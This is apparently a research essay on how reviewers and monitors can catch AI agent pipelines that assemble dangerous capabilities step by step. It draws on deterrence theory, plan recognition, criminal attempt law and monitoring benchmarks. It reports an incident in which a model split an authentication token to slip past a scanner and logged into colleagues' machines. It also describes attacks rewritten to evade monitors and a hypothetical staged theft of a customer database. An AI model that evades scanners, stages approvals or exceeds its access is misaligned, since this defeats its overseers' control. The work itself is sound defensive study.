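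The nine-to-one ratio compares how often states gained land by fait accompli and by threat. It doesn't show that a fait accompli is nine times more likely to succeed, since states may attempt more faits accomplis than threats. A threat that works in private might also leave no record. The 65 cases are individual seizures, so the total doesn't show how many belonged to a series.

In Altman's data, most faits accomplis since 1990 have taken place in territory without a garrison. Colas mentions two explanations, that troops may deter an attack and that states tend to station them in places they value and would defend anyway. He adds that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to make it fail.

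### Ways to hold the line

An exact line is easier to defend than a vague one. During the Cold War, Western troops occupied a clearly defined part of Berlin, so an attack on it would have been unmistakable. The Western commitment to Berlin as a whole was vaguer, so when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could interpret their obligations as not requiring force. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had expected this, and that the wall might not have gone up if the West had been obliged to knock it down.

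A state can also place forces where even a small attack would make a response hard to avoid. Such forces are often called a tripwire. The 12,000 Allied troops in West Berlin could not have defeated the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop there.

Norway went further and tried to take the decision away from the government. A 1949 directive required officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Swiss soldiers carried a similar instruction from 1940. Under such orders, nobody has to compare a slice worth 5 with a fight that would bring losses of 12 when the attack comes.

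Tripwires work by making punishment more likely. Maass prefers denial, which makes the seizure difficult. A defender can fortify important places, detect attacks sooner and slow the attacker before it is firmly in control. These measures don't depend on whether the defender will still want to fight afterwards. NATO decided in 2016 to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states, and Maass thinks such troops deter salami tactics better if they add to the local defence than if they serve only as a tripwire.

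After a seizure, the defender may still reverse it by less direct means. In 1945, French forces occupied part of the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France intended to annex as a minor adjustment of the frontier. They announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Harry Truman told the French leader Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the French withdrew without any shots being fired between the allies.

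Schelling also suggests being unpredictable. A state that can't guard every part of a line may still get some protection by occasionally reacting strongly to a small violation, so that its rival can't count on any particular loophole.

### The trouble with fixed lines

A clear line also shows a rival how far it can go. *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (Maass, 2025) describes such a line in international law. The UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack, which makes an open invasion riskier for the attacker. But if a rival uses sabotage, cyberattacks or fishing boats that serve as a militia, the victim has to decide whether to be the first to use force, so the line also deters retaliation. Strategists call such aggression short of war the gray zone.

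Maass argues that legally allowing armed retaliation against these acts would not help much. A rival chooses them when the victim doesn't want a war, and legal permission would not make war more attractive. That permission could also give states a new pretext for attacking first. Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, so those countries may back out.

Maass proposes instead that states define gray-zone aggression in law, criminalize its methods, and share intelligence and police work so that fewer attempts succeed. This would add a second line below the first, with its own borderline cases. He warns, for example, that propaganda can closely resemble political speech.

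Resisting small advances can also start a much larger conflict. In the earlier example, the defender may not know whether the rival wants only one slice worth 5 or the remaining 95 as well. If resistance means a loss of 12 and is sure to work, it is worthwhile even if there is only an 8% chance that the rival wants everything, because the expected loss from yielding is 5 + 0.08 × 95 = 12.6. If resistance also carries a 5% risk of starting a war with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from resisting rises from 12 to 62, and resistance is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival wants everything is above 60%.

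Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, argues that if the United States can answer such challenges only by threatening violence, it must either repeatedly risk war over stakes that don't justify one or do nothing. The aggressor can also misjudge the risk. When Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, he probably didn't intend to trigger the Israeli invasion that followed, according to Jackson.

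A state that promises to defend everything may also find itself defending places it doesn't value. Schelling explains that American promises depended on one another, because giving way in one place would have made promises elsewhere less believable. The United States might have preferred it if the Communists had taken Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, in 1949. But by 1958 it felt unable to give the island up under pressure. Its ally Chiang Kai-shek had made it even harder for Washington to stay out by moving many of his best troops there. Schelling also warned that if Congress passed formal resolutions for every small piece of the world, each one would mean less.

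The rival may not have a plan. The fall of Ukraine's president in 2014 apparently surprised Putin, and Maass thinks he would have preferred to keep that president in power instead of seizing Crimea. After a series of small advances succeeds, observers can easily see a design that was never there. This is less of a problem for a defender who holds a fixed line than for one who tries to guess the rival's aims, since the first resists the same step either way. But if the rival wanted only one slice, the defender has given up 12 to save 5.

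### What a plan reviewer can borrow

A plan reviewer has an easier job than a defending state. The pipeline needs her approval before it acts, so refusing a plan leaves things as they are and doesn't risk a war. Suppose each plan would do the mail-order company 5 units of harm, and refusing it would do 2 units of harm through lost convenience. Salami tactics depend on resistance doing more harm than the loss of a single slice, and here it does less. She can refuse the first plan and the twentieth for the same reason, and she doesn't need a reputation for toughness.

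The first few steps may do almost no harm while the later ones do a lot, as when ten plans each give the nightly job access to one more record system. A fixed limit of eight systems stops the series without anyone having to argue about the ninth. But the company also loses whatever the ninth plan would have been worth, which may be considerable if the plan was useful and harmless.

Schelling's reasoning about reputation carries over less well, because a state that resists once hopes its rival will remember, and the planners Drexler has in mind don't remember earlier cycles. A refusal therefore may not stop the same request from coming back the following week. If each of twenty requests has a 10% chance of getting past a tired reviewer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. The company would do better to link each repeated request to the earlier refusals and to enforce the line in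 software, much as Norway tried to take the decision away from a government under pressure.

The bargaining models suggest that reviewers should be firmest about permissions that make later refusals less likely or less effective, such as permission to edit the list of permissions, choose the reviewers or approve spending. Granting one is like ceding a ridge that would help the other side win the next war, so reviewers should refuse even when the immediate use is trivial.

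The reviewer loses her advantage if the pipeline acts first and reports afterwards, or if outsiders already depend on what it has done, as the parcel carrier did. The burden of reversing the change then falls on her, as it does on a state faced with a fait accompli. Truman's method may still work, because a pipeline normally depends on the company for computing power, credentials and money, and the company can withhold them until someone undoes the change. That leverage lasts only while the pipeline can't get these elsewhere. An outside account with its own funds would weaken it, even if the account was opened for an ordinary reason.

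## Can a preparatory step be recognised before it is used?

A reviewer would refuse a request for an outside account if she knew someone meant to use the account to escape the company's control. But the request looks the same when a team only wants to publish delivery statistics. Supporters of foresight expect a careful reviewer to see the difference in time, while those who prefer limits doubt that it is visible until someone uses the account.

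Computer scientists call this task plan recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal from the actions observed so far. Their methods show fairly precisely when an observer can tell what a step is for.

### What a step reveals about its goal

Most early methods compared an agent's actions with a library of known plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced this library with a description of the possible actions and a list of possible goals. For each goal, a planning program finds the most efficient plan, then the most efficient plan that includes the observed steps in the order they occurred. If the second plan is less efficient than the first, the method rules the goal out.

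In one example, an agent rearranges six lettered blocks to spell YEAR, YEAST or TRAY, each of which takes at least 14 moves. An observer sees the agent take T off A, later take R off E, and then pick up T. Only a plan for TRAY can include all three moves without becoming longer, so TRAY is the only goal left.

This method fails if the agent ever wastes a move, because it may then rule out every goal. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. For each goal G and observed steps O, they compare the cheapest plan that includes the steps with the cheapest plan that doesn't:

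Δ = cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = e^(−βΔ)

The constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. Bayes' rule then combines this with P(G), the probability of the goal before anyone saw a step:

P(G | O) = α × P(O | G) × P(G)

where α makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time on a grid, as in another of their examples, adapted here, and each move has a cost of 1. Goal M is three squares straight up. Goals L and R are in the same row as M, two columns to its left and right. All three goals are equally likely at first, β is 1, and the agent's first move is up.

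| Goal | Cheapest plan with that move | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | P(O given G) | Probability after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 26.6% |
| M | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.88 | 46.8% |
| R | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 26.6% |

Going up is on a shortest route to all three goals. It is evidence for M over L and R because an agent heading for M would have to step aside and come back to avoid it, while an agent heading for L or R could just as well have started sideways. A step is strong evidence of a goal if taking it on the way to that goal requires little extra effort, avoiding it requires a lot, and this isn't equally true of the other goals.

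By this standard, the cloud account is weak evidence of the planner's goal. If doing without it would add 3 to the cost of publishing statistics and 3 to the cost of stealing the database, Δ is −3 for both goals, and the reviewer learns nothing about which one the planner has. A thief with several equally good routes is even harder to recognise, because avoiding any single step adds little or nothing to the plan's cost. Ramírez and Geffner point out that the true goal may not be rated the most likely even when the agent takes an optimal route to it.

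The method nevertheless did well in tests. In a set of computer intrusion problems with 15 possible goals, it was given only 10% of the attacker's actions and still always had the true goal among its top candidates, with 1.8 candidates tied on average. Given half the actions, it left only the true goal. But the 15 possible goals always included the true one, and the attackers took optimal routes without trying to hide. The experimenters also sampled the visible actions from the whole plan, so even the 10% sample could include a step near the end, whereas a reviewer in cycle 1 sees only the beginning.

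### How language models do

In an open agency, language models would do much of this work. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four models on standard planning problems without giving them examples or extra training. Each model received the possible actions, the starting situation, an average of about 14 candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. It had to score every goal and name the most likely one, with ties allowed.

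They compared the models with a conventional program that uses landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take at some point. The program picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed.

| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions | Goals named with 10% of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 |
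| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those named. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, got its high score on sparse evidence partly by naming about five goals per answer. A reviewer who followed up all five would usually find that one was right and four were wrong, but in a third of cases all five would be wrong.

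GPT-4o hardly improved when it was given the whole plan. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge about which goals are plausible instead of using the new evidence. Some of its explanations also contradicted its scores, such as a claim that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no usable answer. All four models were overconfident when given few actions, and the order of the candidate goals affected their answers.

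GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time of the tests, and newer ones may do better. The models also had to give their scores before their reasons, which may have made their results worse. But the task was again easier than a real case, because the true goal was always on the list, the agent hid nothing, and the visible actions came from all parts of the plan. At the mail-order company, someone would first have to think of "send the customer database to a stranger" as a possible goal of a plan about parcels.

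### How long two goals can look the same

An organisation that controls the environment can make goals easier to tell apart before anyone acts. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measure the problem by **worst-case distinctiveness**, the largest number of steps an agent can take on an optimal route to its goal while those steps still fit an optimal route to some other goal. The higher this number, the longer an observer may have to wait to identify the agent's goal.

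One example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international. Passengers for either gate can walk straight ahead for four steps before they have to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single well-placed barrier makes them turn at once, which lowers the value to 0 because their first step reveals which gate they are heading for. Nobody has to walk further than before.

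The method looks for such barriers by trying to remove actions from the two routes that stay together longest. It rejects any removal that would lengthen the shortest route to a goal. With 30 minutes allowed per problem, it found removals that separated the routes sooner in 47% of the problems in one family of tests, but in only 21%, 14% and 9% in the other three.

Approval steps can have barriers too. Suppose that requests at the mail-order company have to come in the order shown here, and that honest teams can work either from a full copy of the customer database or from an extract with only the fields they need:

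| Goal | Steps |
|---|---|
| Weekly list for the carrier | Account, full copy or extract, permission to send files, send the list |
| Nightly digest for staff | Account, full copy or extract, nightly job |
| Theft of the database | Account, full copy, permission to send files, send the database |

The carrier's list and the theft can share three steps, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3. If the company stops letting teams produce the list from a full copy, the two plans separate at the second step. The digest can still share the account and the full copy with the theft, so the value falls only to 2. If the digest also has to use an extract, both honest plans share only the account with the theft, and neither is longer than before. The value for the whole set stays at 2 because the list and the digest still share the account and the extract, but mistaking one for the other does no harm.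 The account remains ambiguous, but a request for the full copy now stands out because ordinary work no longer needs it.

This suggests replacing general-purpose approvals with narrower ones wherever the narrower ones are just as convenient. This approach works less well for money and computing power, which are useful for almost any goal. A company could still divide them by purpose, though it would lose some flexibility.

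The calculation assumes that agents take the shortest route and that the observer sees every step. A thief could take an extra step, requesting the extract first to look ordinary and the full copy afterwards. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* extends the measure to agents that depart from the best route, either on purpose or out of naivety. No observer who sees only the steps can be certain of the goal while two goals still fit every step so far. Hidden steps make this period longer, so *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* examines where best to place sensors, which in a pipeline would be logs.

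An honest planner can also help by making its goal easier to recognise. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström) describes a method that chooses the plan whose goal an observer can most easily tell apart from the alternatives. If a pipeline required its planners to choose plans this way, a needlessly ambiguous plan would itself be a reason to investigate.

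### Adding up weak evidence

Even when no step settles the matter, each may make a staged sequence slightly more likely. The evidence combines by multiplication:

odds after the steps = odds before × ratio for step 1 × ratio for step 2 × …

Each ratio is the probability of seeing such a step in a staged project divided by its probability in an ordinary one. If one project in 1,000 is staged, the odds start at 1 to 999.

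| Steps seen | Probability of staging if each ratio is 2 | If each ratio is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.6% |
| 38 | over 99.9% | 51% |

If each step is twice as likely in a staged project as in an ordinary one, the reviewer reaches even odds at the tenth step; if each is only 1.2 times as likely, she needs 38 steps. At the mail-order company, the dangerous set was complete after four. For her to reach even odds by then, each step would have to be about 5.6 times as likely in a staged project, and none of the four approvals appears to come close to that.

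Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the steps are independent once we know whether the project is staged, and real steps often aren't. If one team asks for more access than it needs in each of ten plans because it copies the same template, the ten requests amount to roughly one piece of evidence. The probability of staging is then about 0.2%, not 51%.

The table also assumes that every step raises the odds of staging. Suppose instead that the reviewer looks for one sign, such as a request for more access than the stated use requires, and that it appears in 40% of staged steps and 20% of ordinary ones. Finding the sign doubles the odds of staging, while not finding it multiplies them by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Even in a staged project, about 60% of steps would lack the sign and so lower the odds.

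The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to make decisions with evidence that arrives in this way. In his sequential test, the observer keeps a running product of the ratios, starting from 1. She raises the alarm if it reaches an upper limit, clears the project if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for another step. If she accepts a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary projects and a miss in 10% of staged ones, the limits are approximately:

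- **Upper:** (1 − 0.1) / 0.001 = 900
- **Lower:** 0.1 / (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.1

With the sign just described, Wald's approximation implies that the test needs an average of about 56 steps to reach a decision on a staged project and about 25 on an ordinary one. For independent steps like these, no test with the same error rates needs fewer on average, so reducing the 56 without more errors requires better signs. Among 100,000 projects, 100 of them staged, the test would correctly flag about 90 staged projects and wrongly flag about 100 ordinary ones.

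A reviewer can act without even odds that a project is staged, so these figures are less damaging to foresight than they look. After five steps with a ratio of 2, about one such project in 32 is staged. That is enough to justify asking what the account is for or restricting a permission to one file, though not shutting the project down. Less disruptive responses need less evidence, and the least disruptive are close to the limits that the other side recommends.

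### Preparation and attempt in criminal law

The law generally punishes an attempted crime but not mere preparation, and criminal courts have tried for well over a century to decide when a step towards a crime counts as an attempt. In *R v Eagleton* (1855), an English court upheld the conviction of a baker who had supplied underweight loaves to the poor and claimed payment for them, although the authorities caught him before they paid. The court distinguished acts "immediately connected" with an offence from acts that lead to it only remotely. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, a New Zealand case note, argues that this distinction gives no way to tell the two kinds of act apart.

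The New Zealand judge John Salmond proposed a clearer test in a 1902 textbook and applied it in *R v Barker* (1924). He held that an act is an attempt only if the act itself shows its criminal purpose. Evidence from elsewhere can't make an innocent-looking act an attempt. According to the New Zealand Herald (1924), Barker had written to a boy, met him, and later admitted that he intended an indecent assault. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction.

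Under Salmond's test, a reviewer would have to pass all four approvals at the mail-order company, even if she had found a note explaining the plan to steal the database. New Zealand courts got similarly odd results. In *Campbell and Bradley v Ward* (1955), a man climbed into someone else's car and admitted he wanted to steal the battery. The court found him not guilty of attempted theft because people also get into cars for innocent reasons.

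In *R v Mackie* (1957), the Court of Appeal softened the test by considering an ambiguous act together with the acts before it. Parliament removed the requirement in the Crimes Act 1961, so an act can be an attempt even if it does not unequivocally show the intent.

The Court of Appeal has changed how it decides whether a person has gone beyond preparation. In *R v Wilcox* (1982), police had stopped a car carrying men with balaclavas and loaded air rifles a mile from the post office they planned to rob. Nobody doubted their purpose, but the court held that they were still preparing. Briggs (2018) explains in *Criminal Attempts* that the court thought separate acts of preparation were still only preparation when added together. In *R v Harpur* (2010), the court instead looked at the defendant's conduct as a whole and let strong evidence of his intent affect how it judged the steps he had taken.

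New Zealand's Supreme Court approved this approach in *Johnston v R*, but added that a merely preparatory act remains preparatory even when the intent is clear (quoted in a textbook update, Oxford University Press, 2018). Knowing the plan only helps a court to classify the act. The Chief Justice remarked to counsel at the hearing, "Well there's no test, is there?", according to a transcript from the Courts of New Zealand.

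For an attempt, the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for US states, requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct that the person planned to end in the crime. The step must also strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. vLex's *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that the drafters wanted to widen liability for attempts and included the corroboration requirement to protect innocent people. Hawaii, for instance, enacted a version in 1972.

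Salmond wanted the act alone to raise the odds enough to convict. The Model Penal Code allows other evidence to raise the odds first, then requires the act to confirm that evidence. The Code's approach suits plan reviewers better, because most of their useful evidence will come from outside the step. In these cases, that evidence was letters, text messages and confessions. In a pipeline, it could be earlier drafts, rejected plans, or a message that a planner without memory leaves for its next run. A reviewer who reads only the final plan misses much of the evidence a court would consider.

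Reviewers can also act much earlier than courts, because refusing a plan doesn't send anyone to prison. vLex's *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts* notes that even in criminal law, a more serious crime can justify intervening earlier in the series of acts. By the same reasoning, reviewers should question copying the whole customer database at a stage when they wouldn't need to question copying a web page.

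Prohibiting acts at an earlier stage doesn't make it easier to decide which acts to prohibit. England's Law Commission suggested a general offence of preparation in 2007 and later abandoned the idea. Briggs sees a case for such an offence, but acknowledges the objection that courts would then have to separate criminal preparation from whatever comes before it. A pipeline that prohibited "suspicious preparation" would likewise have to distinguish it from all the ordinary groundwork its builders wanted to do.

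### What would settle the question

None of this research measures how strongly a real preparatory step points to a hidden purpose. Researchers could measure this by giving the same planning model some projects with only the stated task and others with an additional hidden aim that requires several approvals. Reviewers, human or AI, would read the plans in order from the first cycle, without a list of possible aims, and estimate the probability of staging after each plan.

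The experimenters would know which projects were staged, so they could calculate the ratio for each kind of step and check how independent the steps are. They would need many more ordinary projects than staged ones, or false alarms would look rarer than they are in practice. They should also let the planner see which of its plans reviewers had questioned, because a sign that stops working once the planner learns about it is of little use. Tests of monitors that read an agent's work across sessions already cover part of this.

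The case for relying on foresight would be strong if reviewers typically reached useful odds before the dangerous combination was complete, as they would in the four-step example with ratios above 5 or 6. Ratios near 1.2 would favour limits, because even a reviewer who read the evidence perfectly would reach useful odds too late. The result may well differ by type of step, since a request for a full copy of a database would probably reveal far more than a request for an account. If so, a company could rely on reviewers for the revealing steps and limit the others.

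The experiment should include a third group of projects, in which ordinary plans happen to combine into something dangerous. This would measure how many of those projects get past reviewers who are good at recognising a hidden purpose.

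## How much do reviewers gain by seeing earlier sessions?

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described an incident involving a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which some of its staff were using. During one task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments that its program rejoined while running, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. This was the split action mentioned earlier, in which each step could look acceptable on its own.

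Anyone who read the whole record would have known that the model was trying to get around the scanner, because it had written this openly to its user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test it, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other machines under its user's name and tried to log in to some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason.

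OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it replayed, what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught, or how often it interrupted legitimate work. The replays could not have measured false alarms, because they covered only situations with known misbehaviour. The company calls the first version of the monitor deliberately conservative and is still adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which were presumably frequent enough to be a problem.

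A monitor can review a whole session and have no information about the previous one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a monitor for outside developers, describes a system that follows a single conversation and can stop it. The four approvals at the mail-order company could fall in four separate conversations, months apart. The system also checks actions while the agent keeps working, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it.

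### Inside one session

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much it helps a monitor to see the earlier part of a single conversation. It used 582 simulated conversations in which a user divides a harmful task into requests that look harmless separately, and 583 harmless conversations. One monitor judged each of the agent's actions from the current message alone, and another judged it from the whole conversation up to that point. When false alarms were limited to 10% of the harmless conversations, the monitor that saw only the current message caught 78.4% of the harmful ones, and the monitor that saw the whole conversation caught 94.3%.

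Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. It did in only 43.3% of harmful conversations when monitors saw the full history, and in 33.4% when they didn't. Most of the badly timed alarms were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. However, in 20 of the 21 early alarms the researchers inspected, something harmful had already appeared in the conversation. The monitors therefore had more evidence than a series of innocent steps, so these alarms don't clearly show the foresight that supporters of per-cycle review hope for.

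What the monitor was asked to judge also mattered. A third monitor read the whole conversation but judged the combined intent of the tasks, and it caught 95.6% of the divided tasks. When the harmful instruction arrived in material the agent had retrieved, this monitor's false alarm rate never fell below 63%. The monitor that read the same history but judged the agent's actions caught 99.7% of those attacks.

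A single AI model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools. Pramod and colleagues caution against treating high scores as evidence that such monitors are ready to control real traffic.

### A full log and fifty fragments

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, April 2026) presents CSTM-Bench, which tests monitors on attacks that spread over many sessions. It covers 26 types of attack, such as gradually widening an agent's authority or collecting harmless facts that reveal something sensitive when combined. Each of its two sets has 54 scenarios: one for each type of attack, 14 of ordinary work and 14 harmless look-alikes. In one kind of look-alike, a long run of routine approvals ends with a request for one more approval, which the agent's rules allow.

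In the first set, every attack contains at least one session that looks suspicious by itself. To make the harder set, one AI model rewrote the suspicious sessions to sound like authorised work, and a second model judged whether they still looked suspicious. The first model had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses. After up to six attempts per session, 12 of the 26 attacks no longer contained any session that the second model would flag.

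Azarafrooz then compared three readers, all of which used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| What the reader sees | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, harder set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log of all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

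The judge limited to one session and the reader with the full log both lost nearly half their successes on the harder set. The reader with selected fragments lost about a quarter. The full log reduced false alarms but didn't increase the number of attacks caught on either set.

Azarafrooz blames dilution for this. Lack of space doesn't explain it, because even the longest log filled only about 15% of what the model could read at once. On the harder set, the full-log reader missed six attacks that the single-session judge caught. Each log still contained a suspicious session, but most of it looked like a long series of authorised tasks with a few oddities, which reassured the reader that it was routine.

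The full log revealed five of the 12 attacks that could not be seen one session at a time, because the same tools, accounts or files kept reappearing in them. A company could use both readers and investigate whenever either flagged a case. Together they caught 19 attacks, as many as the fragment reader, but they would raise false alarms on at least nine of the 14 look-alikes, compared with three for the fragment reader.

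Other tests suggest that a longer record can make a monitor worse. In *Classifier context rot*, researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program put 800,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of harmless activity before records of an agent doing something dangerous. Leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then missed the danger 2 to 30 times more often. Regular reminders of what to look for helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, while one that kept track of suspicious build-up caught it.

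The advantage of the fragment reader is less certain. It caught 19 of 26 attacks, which is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 86%, while the other reader caught 13, which is compatible with 32% to 68%. An attack-by-attack comparison is more informative. The readers disagreed on eight attacks in the harder set, and the fragment reader was right about seven of them. If the readers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 7% of the time.

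It is also unclear why selection helped. The attack scenarios in the first set had only 22 to 40 messages each, so a limit of 50 would never force the reader to drop any unless it splits messages into smaller pieces. The improvement may come from merging similar messages, or from the different instructions the model received with the fragments. Azarafrooz, the sole author, works at the security company Intrinsec AI. He used only Anthropic's models, both to rewrite the attacks and to detect them, and he advises treating every number as a rough indication.

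### Tracking what someone has acquired

In the harder set of CSTM-Bench, the rewriter fooled the readers by giving each session a respectable purpose. In *Magnet*, published in August 2026, Isak and Dressman argue that a monitor should track what a user has acquired instead of what the user claims to want. A user can give any reason for a request, so one convincing story can defeat a monitor that relies on stated intent. A finished document or a working program is harder to disguise, because its use doesn't depend on why someone asked for it. Isak and Dressman would still keep intent as a separate signal.

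Their detector, Magnet, needs a list of the components that each kind of harm requires. For every session, a language model reads only what the AI assistant produced and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the marks from all of a user's sessions, so that a component counts once it has appeared anywhere. With four components on the list, the plans at the mail-order company would look like this:

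| Cycle | Marks for the plan | Inventory so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1: outside account | 1000 | 1000 |
| 2: copy of the database | 0100 | 1100 |
| 3: nightly job | 0010 | 1110 |
| 4: permission to send files | 0001 | 1111 |

Magnet raises an alarm when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components. If the company chose three quarters, the alarm would come after cycle 3, before the file-sending permission had been requested. It would also come for every honest project that had three of the four components.

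Isak and Dressman first checked that dividing a task can defeat a model's own safeguards. They had experts break two harmful tasks into parts, then tested nine models on the whole tasks and the parts. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task came in one request, 26% when the parts came in sequence in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase.

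They then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches, precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and F1 combines the two:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| History compressed to 20 messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Inventory of acquired components | 75.0% | about 95%, implied by the other two figures | 84.0% |

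Compressed history raised recall by 27 percentage points, and the inventory raised it by only three more. If half of the scenarios were attacks, those three points are about five attacks, too few to show that an inventory is better than a good selection of messages. The compressing detector chose its 20 messages by comparing them with descriptions of the listed attacks, so both methods depended on knowing which attacks to look for.

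The inventory did better against flooding. Isak and Dressman copied messages from one suspicious session up to 25 times, which can push other evidence out of a list of 20. The compressing detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, though it rose at some levels in between. Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the three detectors, which seems to contradict Azarafrooz's finding about dilution. But all three either judge sessions one at a time or select from the history before making an overall judgement, so none of them reads a full log.

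Tracking acquisitions suits an open agency well because it can reveal an unintended build-up, where there is no bad intent to find. It is also easier for the company than for Magnet, because the company can check directly which accounts, copies and permissions exist, while Magnet has to infer from conversations what a user has taken away. The company can also remove an item from the inventory when an account closes or a permission expires, whereas Magnet never removes anything. Without removals, a team that had worked there for ten years would eventually be listed as holding every component.

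But a record of ones and zeros can't measure additive build-up. Access to ten record systems would be marked the same as access to one, so the company would still need a count.

A greater limitation is that the list has to be written in advance. Isak and Dressman compare their method to software that recognises known attacks by their signatures, and concede that it can't discover new combinations. Without a list, reviewers have to recognise a dangerous combination themselves. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) found that AI reviewers approved an average of 24.8% of cumulative code changes known to be vulnerable. The Magnet tests also covered only two kinds of harm and assumed that each attacker used a single account.

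### Linking sessions from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for catching attackers who split a task among several accounts. The monitor scores each request and groups it with similar requests from any account. A language model reads a group's requests together only when the group has built up enough suspicion. Most requests never reach the language model, so the monitor barely slows ordinary users down.

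They hid computer attacks in 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic and ran the same kind of monitor with and without memory of other sessions:

| Harmless traffic | Memory | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | No | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Yes | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | No | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Yes | 65.8% | 1.47% |

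At the higher level of traffic, the monitor with memory had to refuse 4.30% of harmless conversations to catch 85% of attacks, compared with 9.01% without memory. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The recall figures in the table don't show this narrowing clearly, partly because the false-alarm rates differ between the two traffic levels.

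Their method looks for similar requests, and the parts of one computer attack are often similar. Like the US regulators' search for patterns in mergers, it would be less likely to connect the four dissimilar approvals at the mail-order company.

Modest false-alarm rates become a serious problem when staged projects are rare. If half of Magnet's scenarios were attacks, its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. Among the 100,000 projects in the earlier example, 100 of which are staged, Magnet would correctly flag 75 and wrongly flag about 3,600.

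### A test on ordinary work

None of these experiments followed an organisation's ordinary approvals over several months. To do so, researchers could extend the experiment proposed for testing foresight. They would take six months of plans from a working pipeline and insert both staged and unintended sequences into a copy of the records. Different groups of reviewers would then judge the same plans with different information:

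- the current plan only
- the current plan and the full log
- the current plan and an inventory of what earlier plans left behind
- the current plan and a short selection of earlier ones.

All groups would have the same time per plan and the same allowance for false alarms, such as flagging one harmless project in 100. The main result would be the share of dangerous sequences each group stopped before the last step was complete. The researchers should vary how much ordinary work separates the steps, since this dilution may matter more over six months than over 30 sessions. If reviewers use a list of dangerous combinations, the people who write it must not know which ones the researchers inserted.

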